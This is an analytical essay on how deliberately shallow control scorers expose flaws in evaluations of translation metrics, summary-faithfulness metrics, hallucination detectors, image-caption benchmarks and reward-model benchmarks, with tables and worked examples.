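The control gives every system the same average score, yet its SPA for Spanish was higher than BLEU's, 0.580 to 0.512. If SPA had used a neutral p-value of 0.5 for every pair, the control could not have scored below 0.5, because no p-value is more than 0.5 away from that. It scored 0.406 for German. Apparently the significance test returned the same extreme p-value, 0 or 1, whenever two systems had equal scores. The control would then get nearly a full point or nearly nothing for each pair that human ratings clearly separated, depending on which system the organisers listed first.

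The reference-only control also gives all systems the same score, and its almost identical results (0.405, 0.581 and 0.545) fit this explanation. The 0.580 therefore reflects no ability to rank systems, but BLEU's 0.512 looks poor beside it.

### Sixteen language pairs

For 2025, the organisers listed the source-only and translation-only controls among the baselines. Lavie and colleagues explain that if either control ranked competitively, it would suggest that the evaluation was too easy or prone to spurious correlations. The source-only control was a newer version trained on WMT data up to 2024, while the translation-only control was trained on data up to 2022.

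The table gives their scores in the main results and for six of the language pairs, with ranks in brackets. Metrics share ranks as before, so the 45 metrics in the main results fall into 20 ranks for systems and 38 for segments.

| Language pair | Translation-only, SPA | Source-only, SPA | Translation-only, acc_eq | Source-only, acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 pairs with references | 0.572 (16) | 0.509 (19) | 0.494 (17) | 0.193 (37) |
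| English to Egyptian Arabic | 0.241 (13) | 0.466 (8) | 0.369 (13) | 0.370 (12) |
| English to Czech | 0.603 (8) | 0.598 (8) | 0.523 (7) | 0.121 (27) |
| English to Icelandic | 0.819 (6) | 0.478 (10) | 0.660 (9) | 0.131 (30) |
| English to Korean | 0.638 (6) | 0.523 (7) | 0.457 (7) | 0.460 (7) |
| English to Maasai | 0.545 (6) | 0.546 (6) | 0.489 (6) | 0.493 (5) |
| English to Russian | 0.551 (6) | 0.598 (5) | 0.506 (8) | 0.143 (24) |

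The translation-only control ranked 19th of 45 by segment-level average, so Lavie and colleagues put it too strongly when they write that the controls "rank lowly throughout". This control scored above CometKiwi (0.484), which also uses the source text, and above all 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted as judges.

The source-only control's occasional good ranks are less worrying. When the organisers ranked metrics for Maasai against a second set of human scores, every metric got the same acc_eq, 0.673, presumably because humans gave equal scores to 67.3% of the pairs and no metric could do better than predicting a tie for every pair. A high segment-level rank on data like these is not evidence that a metric is good.

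For most other language pairs, the source-only control seems to have scored higher than it should have. Its score should have equaled the share of translation pairs that humans tied, which is the lowest score possible after tie calibration. For English to Czech, the language model Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.053, so humans tied at most 5.3% of translation pairs, yet the control scored 0.121.

Rounding error is the most likely explanation. In the organisers' plots, the control's average scores for different systems differ by up to about one ten-millionth of a point, so the program evidently didn't return the same number every time it scored the same source. These differences break some ties at random, which raises acc_eq when human raters rarely give tied scores, as it did for the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM. This may also be why the control scored just above MetricX-25 for Korean, 0.460 to 0.456.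 Rounding the control's scores to five decimal places before ranking it would prevent this.

### Why did simple metrics lead?

Surprisingly, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the first three ranks at segment level in 2025. All three measure how similar a translation is to the reference, and YiSi-1 and BERTScore use a language model to compare the meanings of words. MetricX, whose 2024 version had shared first place overall, was in the tenth rank at segment level.

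Lavie and colleagues offer several possible reasons. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the segments were longer and therefore fewer, and the languages and the quality of the translations varied more than before. The simple metrics had also done better than expected at the system level, where they found that replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy made little difference.

Removing translation systems whose developers might have tuned them to score well on automatic metrics raised COMET's average SPA from 0.709 to 0.770, while the averages for chrF and YiSi-1 hardly changed. Tuning had probably inflated COMET's scores for some systems.

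The translation-only control gained the most, however, rising from 0.572 to 0.684. Developers are unlikely to have tuned their systems to a deliberately flawed metric. But the control starts from the same language model as COMET and was trained on similar human scores, so text that scores well on COMET may also score well on the control. This suggests that tuning exploited features that a metric can reward without comparing the translation with its source. The evidence isn't conclusive, because removing systems also changes how hard the rest are to rank.

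The controls help more with Arabic. Many systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues describe similar failures for Bhojpuri, where some systems produced a mixture of languages. Such mistakes are easy to detect by measuring a translation's overlap with a reference in the right variety.

For Arabic, the source-only control, which ties every pair, had an acc_eq of 0.370. MetricX-25 and GEMBA-v2, an updated GEMBA-MQM, had exactly the same score, while BERTScore got 0.672. The version of MetricX-25 that reads the reference also got 0.370, so access to a reference wasn't enough to beat the control.

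The control also changes how to interpret the organisers' test of whether metrics can detect catastrophic translations, which are those a human scored below 10 out of 100. The organisers measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged. For Arabic, most metrics scored between 76% and 84%, at most 8 points above the source-only control, which scored 76%. A metric can get 76% by flagging every translation if about 61% of them are catastrophic. The second human annotator scored 98%.

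That 61% would also explain the ties. If nearly all of those translations scored zero, two translations picked at random would both have a zero about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). Most of the ties for Arabic would then be between equally bad translations.

The next table shows how much Arabic and Bhojpuri affect the segment-level averages. The last column is recalculated from the published results for the other 12 pairs.

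| Metric | 14 pairs | Without Arabic and Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.546 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.534 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| COMET | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.542 |
| **Translation-only control** | 0.494 | 0.507 |
| **Source-only control** | 0.193 | 0.182 |

Without those two languages, the reference-based MetricX-25 moves ahead of YiSi-1, and the simple metrics lose most of their lead. Discarding the two languages would be wrong, because writing in the wrong dialect is a real failure that metrics ought to detect. But the result looks more like a serious blind spot in a few languages than a general decline of trained metrics.

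The simple metrics were weak for English to Russian, where YiSi-1 and chrF had an SPA of 0.557 and 0.542, below the 0.598 that the source-only control reached by accident. The Russian reference was poor, ranking between 9th and 11th of 19 when annotators scored it alongside the systems' translations. Lavie and colleagues found that overlap metrics lost the most accuracy when the reference was bad.

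### The language models' low segment scores

General-purpose language models did well at ranking systems but badly at ranking translations of the same segment. Claude 4, for example, averaged 0.833 on SPA but only 0.352 on acc_eq. The organisers' prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and described what 0, 33, 66 and 100 meant, which may have encouraged the models to give many translations the same score.

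The Czech results support this. Claude 4 scored 0.281, but humans tied so few pairs that random guessing would have scored at least 0.47. Unless Claude 4 ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly, it must have tied well over a third of them. In that case, adding tiny random noise to its scores would have raised its expected result to at least 0.47 without improving its judgment.

The organisers could have measured how much of each language model's low rank was due to ties by entering a noisy copy of the model. They didn't enter any such copies, and the two controls they did enter can't test for this.

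Those two controls also cannot show whether the ranking overrates similarity to a reference, because neither uses one. To save annotators' time, the organisers collected human scores only for the half of the segments that the systems translated most differently, as measured by chrF. Choosing segments this way might have given chrF an advantage. Ranking the metrics on a random sample of segments as well would test this.

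Another useful control would identify only the language, dialect and script of a translation. If it did nearly as well as BERTScore on Arabic, most of BERTScore's success there would come from recognising the right variety.

### From control to tool

The difficult texts of 2025 came from an offshoot of the source-only control. The organisers wanted them because, as *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* shows, the best system for each language in the 2024 data almost always scored between 90 and 100 points, which left little room to distinguish good systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the report on the translation systems themselves, has the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Perrella and Proietti co-wrote it.

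The control already predicted difficulty, so Proietti's group needed little more than new training data to turn it into an estimator. They retrained it on WMT data up to 2023, tested it on the 2024 data, and then trained a second version that also used the 2024 data.

The first version's correlation with difficulty (0.182) was slightly higher than that of a method that required much more computation, in which four models translated each text and XCOMET scored the results (0.177). The number of rare words had almost no correlation with difficulty (−0.040).

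The estimator was useful despite its seemingly low correlation of 0.182. In a simulation of choosing the hardest part of the 2024 test set, selecting texts with the estimator lowered the average human score much more than selecting them by length or by asking a language model. Those two methods did little better than random selection.

The researchers also read 200 texts that the second version had rated as very easy or very hard. The hard ones often had complex constructions, such as "City get a nice easy draw at home", or were incomplete sentences, such as headlines. One of the easiest was the single word "Washington".

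The estimator relies too heavily on length, the same flaw that made the control useful. Its difficulty ratings correlated at 0.66 with text length, compared with 0.22 for difficulty measured by human scores. Some of this gap is expected, because a prediction can reflect only the predictable part of difficulty, and length is easy to use. Still, a test set chosen with the estimator will tend to contain longer texts than difficulty alone would justify.

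It also targets texts that are hard for machines in particular. Scores for the human translator's work correlated only weakly with scores for the four systems compared (0.109 to 0.137), while the systems' scores correlated somewhat more with one another (0.151 to 0.221).

### What hard texts do to the control

Choosing texts with a source-only estimator makes a source-only control less informative. If the estimator rates all the chosen texts as hard, a closely related control will give them similar scores, and this reduced variation makes its scores less useful for predicting the human scores.

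A standard formula gives the approximate effect on a pooled Pearson correlation:

new correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation before selection, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of the control's scores after selection divided by their spread before. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter around it. If selection halved the spread of the source-only control's scores, its correlation of 0.540 in the 2023 Chinese-to-English data would fall to about 0.31.

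The control would then rank much lower under pooling, even though pooling was just as flawed. Other metrics could still gain by predicting the differences in difficulty that the estimator had missed. Someone who saw only the control's low rank might wrongly conclude that pooling was safe. Better tests would be to train a separate control on other features of the source or to run the original control on a random sample of texts.

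The real effect could be smaller. Hard texts leave more room for errors, so human scores may vary more from one text to another, which could partly offset the narrower range of predictions. In any case, selection can't explain the source-only control's low segment-level rank in 2025, because acc_eq gave no credit for predicting difficulty.

Hard texts might have lowered the translation-only control's rank more directly. Proietti and colleagues suspected that the control did well in 2024 because the translations were so good that they differed mainly in fluency. Harder texts should produce more errors of meaning, which the control often can't detect, and its fall in 2025 fits this explanation. But the organisers also changed the languages, most of the human scoring and the set of competing metrics. Scoring easy and hard texts from the same year separately would isolate the effect of difficulty.

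The 2026 competition changed the human scoring again by showing annotators several translations side by side. WMT (2026) scheduled the results for its conference in Budapest on 28–29 October. The side-by-side view might help annotators notice errors of meaning, or it might draw their attention to differences in wording. If the translation-only control correlated better with the new scores than with ordinary scores for the same translations, that would be a reason to suspect that the view draws attention to wording.

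## Have shallow controls exposed evaluations outside translation?

In at least three areas outside translation, very simple scorers have matched or beaten more sophisticated ones. Counting copied words worked about as well as trained metrics for ranking summarisation systems by accuracy. Checking an answer's length seemed to detect false answers better than elaborate detectors did. Programs without access to a picture chose the right caption for it more often than models that were given the picture.

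Researchers introduced some of these controls to test a suspicion and others only after noticing something odd in their results. This difference affects how much the results prove.

### Copied words in summaries

A summary is faithful if the source article supports everything in it. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared FactCC and DAE, two metrics trained to detect unfaithful summaries, with two measures of copying, coverage and density. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the article, and density reflects the length of the passages the summary copies.

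Neither measure can show whether a summary's claims are accurate. If an article reports that a minister denied taking money and a colleague admitted taking it, a summary that swaps the two people copies about as many words from the article as a correct one.

The table shows how often each metric ranked two summarisation systems in the same order as human judges. The last column includes only systems that scored above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and copied relatively little, as the best systems did.

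| Metric | All 16 systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| **Density** | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| **Coverage** | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| New metric, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so density's lead over DAE is less than one pair. But DAE was trained to check summaries against articles, so it should have been well ahead of density. On individual summaries, DAE's scores correlated at 0.76 with density and only 0.38 with human judgments.

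Density is a less certain control than the source-only control in translation. It uses both texts, and a summary copied word for word is almost always faithful, so some of its success is legitimate. The last column is more informative because it compares systems that all copy little, so measuring copying does little to help rank them. The trained metrics failed on these systems too, ranking them less accurately than a coin toss would. The exact percentages are uncertain because this group is small and its human scores are close together.

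Durmus and colleagues built the new metric by training a network on FactCC's data. They also trained it to make density harder for a second network to predict from the first network's internal representation. The same network trained without this second objective got 77.9% and 27.7%, so the improvement came from relying less on density.

For chatbots' replies, the controls were length and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Neither takes the preceding conversation into account, so they are much more clearly flawed than density. On one of three datasets, TopicalChat, a combination of the two correlated significantly better with human scores than any trained metric did. On PersonaChat, a trained metric called USL-H did slightly better. On DailyDialog, perplexity did about as well as USL-H, but USL-H's correlation was only 0.094, so the result is stronger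 evidence of weak competing metrics than of a shortcut.

Durmus and colleagues chose these controls as a test, and earlier work had given them a reason to suspect word overlap. That makes it less likely that they tried many features and reported only those that happened to do well. But they didn't state where each control should rank, which matters most for density. They suggested that each research community agree on a standard set of controls, which would also settle the choice before anyone saw the results. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) partly does this by reporting how closely metrics follow perplexity, length, coverage and density.

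### Easy and hard summaries

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small network as a shallow control to predict human judgments of whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. Its only inputs were simple features, such as the overlap in word pairs and names, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary was than the source.

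They then used the network to sort summaries from other datasets by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network classified it correctly and confidently, hard if the network was confidently wrong, and medium otherwise. All six metrics they tested, including one that prompted GPT-4o-mini for a score, did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones.

This suggests that the metrics use similar features, but mislabeled summaries are also overrepresented among the network's apparent mistakes. If 5% of the human labels are wrong at random and the network is right about 80% of the summaries, it disagrees with 23% of the labels (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95). About 17% of the labels it disagrees with are wrong, compared with about 1% of those it agrees with. A flawless metric would therefore appear 99% accurate where the network agrees with the labels but only 83% accurate where it disagrees.

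Ramprasad and Wallace also altered the summaries, which gives better evidence because it changes one thing at a time. Adding the fragment "the document discusses" to a summary raised the scores of four metrics by about 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, adding the fragment raised the score from the metric MiniCheck for a claim about water having a "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49, and the fragment alone scored 0.98.

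They found the fragment by searching high-scoring summaries for common phrases, so most added phrases would probably change scores less. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed, but it had a different weakness. In about 3% of cases where the source article had been doctored to contradict well-known facts, it scored a true statement that the article didn't support above a false one that the article supported. With genuine articles, it preferred the unsupported statement only 0.2% of the time.

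The shallow network was part of the experiment's design, but it was never ranked against the metrics. Unlike density, it therefore doesn't show that existing rankings would place a shallow metric too high. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend harder examples and several edited versions of each summary, some with errors of varying severity and some with harmless changes.

### Answer length and false answers

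Language models sometimes hallucinate, giving fluent but false answers. A hallucination detector gives each answer a suspicion score, for example by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Researchers usually rank detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

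To compute AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right, and many have used ROUGE-L to label them automatically. It compares an answer with a reference answer:

ROUGE-L = 2 × words shared in the same order / (words in answer + words in reference)

A common rule counts an answer as right if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example in which the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". The model's correct 12-word answer, which ended in 1813, has a ROUGE-L of 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels it wrong. With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every correct answer longer than five words. Yet it accepts the wrong answer "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", because half the words match.

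The paper compared these labels with those of an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which considered whether an answer meant the same as the reference. Mistral, a small language model, answered three sets of questions without being shown examples first. Four of the nine detectors had these average results:

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer length** | 0.908 | 0.644 |
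| EigenScore (consistency of the model's internal states) | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across answers) | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

Length ranked first under the ROUGE-L labels and fourth under the judge's. On questions taken from Google searches, ROUGE-L counted 7.8% of Mistral's answers as right, while the judge accepted 39.0%. ROUGE-L must therefore have rejected at least four fifths of the answers the judge accepted.

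Apart from length itself, perplexity had the largest fall on any one set of questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the new figure instead of the old one.

When the prompt included examples of short answers, about the same share of answers from another model, Llama, were accepted under both kinds of labels. Length then scored 0.692 with ROUGE-L labels, well below perplexity's 0.783. This supports the idea that length led earlier mainly because long answers were mislabelled.

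### When labels and detectors share a mistake

Any automatic labelling makes mistakes, but many of them don't harm a ranking. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the harm depends on whether the mistakes are related to the detectors' scores.

Let p be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and q the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, their result simplifies to

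measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

The last factor is the same for every detector, so random mistakes pull all detectors towards 0.5 without changing their order, as long as p + q is more than 1.

The ranking of detectors can change when the labels and a detector are wrong for the same reason. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as incorrect, and many detectors tend to flag long answers. One common detector multiplies the probabilities that the model assigned to each word of its answer and flags the answer if the product is low. Every probability is below 1, so each extra word lowers the product. When this detector flags a correct answer that ROUGE-L marked as incorrect for its length, the evaluation counts the flag as a success.

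In this invented example, each reference is one word long, and the wrong answers don't contain it. A higher suspicion score means that a detector rates an answer as more likely to be wrong.

| Answer | Truth | ROUGE-L label | Suspicion by length (words) | Suspicion by a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| B | Right | Right | 3 | 4 |
| C | Right | Wrong | 12 | 2 |
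| D | Right | Wrong | 14 | 3 |
| E | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |
| F | Wrong | Wrong | 13 | 6 |
| **AUROC with true labels** | | | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **AUROC with ROUGE-L labels** | | | 0.875 | 0.75 |

Length does no better than chance at separating the four right answers from the two wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs, and the wrong answer is longer in four of them.

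ROUGE-L labels two answers right and four wrong, which again gives eight pairs. The answer labelled wrong is longer in seven of them, so length scores 0.875. The perfect detector scores only 0.75, because it correctly rates C and D as less suspicious than B. The formula also gives 0.75, since p is 1 and q is 0.5. By the same formula, length would have stayed at 0.50 if the labelling mistakes had been unrelated to length.

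Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data, using eight detection methods, four language models, four sets of questions and seven ways of labelling the answers. Counts of words or characters were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between numerical representations of the texts. The counts came last when the labels came from AI judges, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

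*The Illusion of Progress* reports better results for length. When Mistral saw examples first, the average length of several answers scored 0.713 with the AI judge's labels, second only to semantic entropy's 0.732. The instructions may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a complete sentence, whereas this study asked for the briefest possible answer and counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer, so length may have been detecting refusals. Length can also be a real sign of error if a model tends to elaborate when it is wrong.

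*The Illusion of Progress* added three length-based detectors to its comparison only after finding that several detectors' scores closely followed length. Trying several simple baselines after seeing the data can produce a winner by luck, but that is unlikely here because answer length ranked first on all three question sets when Mistral was given no examples. The derivation by Santilli and colleagues strengthens the case by explaining why length should perform worse as a detector once the labels no longer penalise long answers.

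Both studies recommend using labels from AI judges. Santilli and colleagues add that researchers should check a judge against human annotators before using it on a new task. They also warn that if the same model serves as judge and as part of a detector, the labels and the detector may again share mistakes.

### Captions without the image

Some benchmarks test whether a model understands how words combine to describe a picture. Given a picture of a girl in white facing a man in black, the model has to choose the correct caption over "a girl in black facing a man in white". Models such as CLIP do this by scoring how well each caption matches the image.

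This resembles comparing translations of the same segment, with the image as the source. A scorer that uses only the captions corresponds to the translation-only control. Grouping can't remove its advantage, because the clue is the difference between the captions.

Simple rules had produced many of the wrong captions in existing benchmarks, such as "The grass is eating the horse." *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested two text-only scorers on those benchmarks. One, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. The table gives their accuracy on five of the ten tasks.

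| Task | Vera | Grammar checker | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

Vera alone beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks, so the result doesn't depend on picking the better of two controls for each task.

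These controls also came after other researchers had published the benchmarks and used them to report progress. The timing matters less here than it did for length. Neither scorer can receive an image, so the defect is certain, and both already existed for other purposes, so nobody had tuned them to expose flaws in these benchmarks.

Hsieh and colleagues also found signs that serious models had learned to use the clue. Training CLIP to reject captions with rule-based replacements raised its accuracy on new captions of that kind to 94.5%, compared with 77.1% after ordinary training and 95.3% for humans. On the researchers' more natural replacement captions, the same model scored 88.3%, only 3.5 points higher than after ordinary training.

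### Rebuilding the wrong captions

SugarCrepe is also the name of the replacement benchmark that Hsieh and colleagues built, in three steps:

1. ChatGPT altered each correct caption by replacing, swapping or adding a detail, with instructions to keep it fluent and sensible.
2. People removed altered captions that still described the image.
3. A program balanced the remaining pairs so that neither Vera nor the grammar checker could tell which caption was correct.

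In the third step, the program calculated how much higher each scorer rated the correct caption than the wrong one in every pair. Suppose that in the same 30 pairs, Vera rates the correct caption about 0.2 higher and the grammar checker rates it about 0.1 higher. In 10 other pairs, they rate the wrong caption higher by the same amounts. The program keeps those 10 and a random 10 of the 30. Repeating this for every combination of score differences left 7,512 pairs.

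Both scorers then got about 50%, and Hsieh and colleagues took this to mean that the earlier clues no longer worked. But the balancing guarantees that result for these two scorers, so the result can't show whether another text-only scorer would find a different clue.

Others soon did. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) used BLIP, a model that can write captions, to estimate how probable each caption was regardless of the image. Choosing the more probable caption was right 74.6% of the time. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, tested more text-only scorers on SugarCrepe:

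| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammar checker used for the balancing | 52.7% |
| Two models from the same family as the grammar checker | 67.8% and 68.5% |
| Captioning model without the image | 79.0% |
| The same model, further trained on COCO captions | 82.4% |
| CLIP, with the image | 72.9% |

The CLIP model in this comparison is fairly small, but even the best of the 17 that Hsieh and colleagues tested averages 81.9% over the same seven categories, no better than the best text-only model.

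One of the remaining clues is length. In 2,754 of the 7,512 pairs, the wrong caption has an added object or attribute, which usually makes it longer. Udandarao and colleagues had a language model, LLaMA 2, choose the caption with the higher total probability, which falls with every added word. When the wrong caption had an added object, the model was right 92.0% of the time, but only 16.3% of the time after they adjusted for length. Always choosing the shorter caption would probably solve most of the 2,754 pairs.

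The source of the captions may be another clue to which ones are correct. People wrote the correct captions for COCO, a large collection of images, and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. A model can learn to recognise the difference in style.

BLIP scored about 86% on SugarCrepe with the image, compared with 74.6% from the text alone, so the image still helps. A score of 80% is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the image, though a high score doesn't prove that the model ignores it.

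Later benchmarks use other repairs. *ConMe* (2024) criticizes SugarCrepe's balancing for considering only the text, and uses information from the image to create wrong captions. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption with different wording. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) prefers SugarCrepe++ because differences in wording alone no longer reveal the answer.

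Udandarao and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks and concluded that filtering with a particular model won't work, because another model can use clues that the filter left in. They recommend taking correct and wrong captions from the same kind of source and having models match several images with several captions at once.

A text-only scorer, however large, can't correctly match two images with two captions when each caption is right for only one image. It gives the same caption the higher score both times, so it gets one of the matches wrong. A model could still use a shortcut that needs both inputs, like the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in premises and hypotheses. Generated images can add another clue, since Udandarao and colleagues found them easy to distinguish from real photographs.

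*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a model on the benchmark's own examples as another way to find shortcuts that don't need the image. A control trained this way could learn clues specific to that benchmark, which ready-made scorers such as Vera might miss. Designers would need to test it on examples left out of its training, because otherwise it could succeed by memorising the answers.

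## What would flawed controls show about benchmarks for reward models and AI judges?

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, which reinforces the answers that score well. An AI judge is a language model used to grade answers or to decide whether an agent completed its task. Both are metrics, and researchers rank them on dedicated benchmarks. RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, pairs each prompt with two answers, one of which is supposed to be better, and measures how often the reward model scores that one higher.

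Hiding the picture from metrics revealed flaws in the caption benchmarks. The equivalent test for reward models and AI judges is to hide the prompt. Researchers have tested individual reward models this way but, it seems, have rarely tested the benchmarks that rank them.

### Two separate fields

One reason may be that few people work on both kinds of evaluator. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, collected up to 300 papers a year on each kind from 2021 to 2025 and used keywords to classify the works they cited. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. Keywords are a rough way to classify papers, but the pattern held every year.

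Gehrmann also tried a translation metric on RewardBench-M, a reward model benchmark that includes pairs of translations. The benchmark's builders had concluded that the harder pairs called for more sophisticated evaluators, but they hadn't tested any translation metrics. CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, picked the better translation into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It nearly matched the best language model on translations into German (68% vs. 69%) but was far behind on translations from Chinese into English (59% vs. 77%).

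The translation-only control could score the same pairs without any changes. If it did nearly as well as GPT-4o, that would be a reason to doubt that the hard pairs test accuracy.

### Why a prompt-only scorer tests nothing

A scorer that reads only the prompt gives both answers the same score, so its result depends only on how the benchmark treats ties. It gets exactly 50% if a tie earns half a point and 0% if a tie earns nothing. The scoring rule also determined the source-only control's result when WMT's scores were grouped by segment.

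For the same reason, these benchmarks can't detect a reward model that favours certain prompts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the demographic details in a prompt and kept the answer identical. A leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, systematically scored the answer higher when the prompt described someone white or male. On RewardBench, this bias would raise the scores of both answers to a prompt equally, so the model's accuracy would not change.

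The favouritism matters when people compare answers to different prompts, for example to pick training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The paper pooled all the answers and kept the 30% that each of six reward models scored highest. The selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

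They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This can't change the order of answers to any one prompt, so the models' accuracy on a benchmark like RewardBench would stay the same. But the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The part of the score that depends on the prompt evidently contained useful information.

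A prompt-only scorer would be a meaningful test of a pooled benchmark like this one. About 26% of the variance in the HelpSteer ratings was between prompts, so by the formula for source-only metrics, the scorer's correlation with the ratings could reach about 0.51 (√0.26). On HelpSteer2, a successor dataset, both the between-prompt share and the maximum correlation were close to zero.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe an easy way to turn an existing reward model into such a scorer by pairing every prompt with the same empty reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." They use it to study reward models rather than to rank them. They also tried selecting answers with a prompt-only predictor and found no clear improvement over the ordinary scores. That is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show how far the predictor was behind those scores.

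### Answers without the question

A scorer that reads only the answers is a more useful control for benchmarks like RewardBench because it can give the two answers different scores. Like the translation-only control, it has some legitimate ability. It can detect bad grammar, rudeness or arithmetic mistakes, but it can't assess whether an answer addresses the question.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why reward models might learn to score answers without using the prompt. Training usually rewards a model for widening the gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer. Each pair of answers normally appears in the data with only one prompt, so the model can do this from the answers alone.

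One study took a reward model that did well on common benchmarks and replaced the prompts with random ones from the same dataset. The gaps between the answers' scores still centred on their original values. An ideal evaluator would presumably have found both answers irrelevant to the new prompt and scored them about equally. However, the test used the model's own training data, where the model may rely on the answers more than it would elsewhere.

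To measure this reliance, Mao and colleagues split each score gap into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part. Suppose a reward model compares a friendly, page-long explanation of inflation with a one-sentence definition. It scores the explanation 3 points higher when the prompt asks for a lesson for ten-year-olds, and 1 point higher when it asks for a glossary entry.

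The method subtracts the same constant from both gaps so that the model has no preference on average. To find the constant, it converts each remaining gap g into a probability of preferring the explanation, 1 / (1 + e^−g), and requires these probabilities to average one half. If the two prompts are equally likely to have produced these answers, the constant is 2. The remaining gaps are +1 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. So the prompt does affect the model's preference, but the model's general preference for the explanation has a larger effect.

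Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free part to improve training, by starting with pairs for which it is small. The prompt-free part could also serve as a control, because ranking the answers in each pair by it alone would show how many of a benchmark's questions a model can get right without the prompt.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, came closer to running such a control. They had a language model write several solutions to each maths problem, used a reward model to choose one, and checked whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct. They repeated this with the problem removed from the reward model's input, and then with a different problem in its place. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems.

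| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Problem removed | Problem swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the problem, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement from selection. The Skywork percentages are less reliable because the original improvement was only 2 or 3 points. The Llama models lost more than the paper suggests by calling the loss minor.

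Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that people overstate how well the models understand the problem. The last column complicates this conclusion, because it shows that these models do compare the solution with the problem when they are given one. Swapping the problems eliminated nearly all of the improvement for three of the four models, whereas a scorer that ignored the problem would have given the same results. Changing only the numbers in a problem also affected the scores more than removing the problem did.

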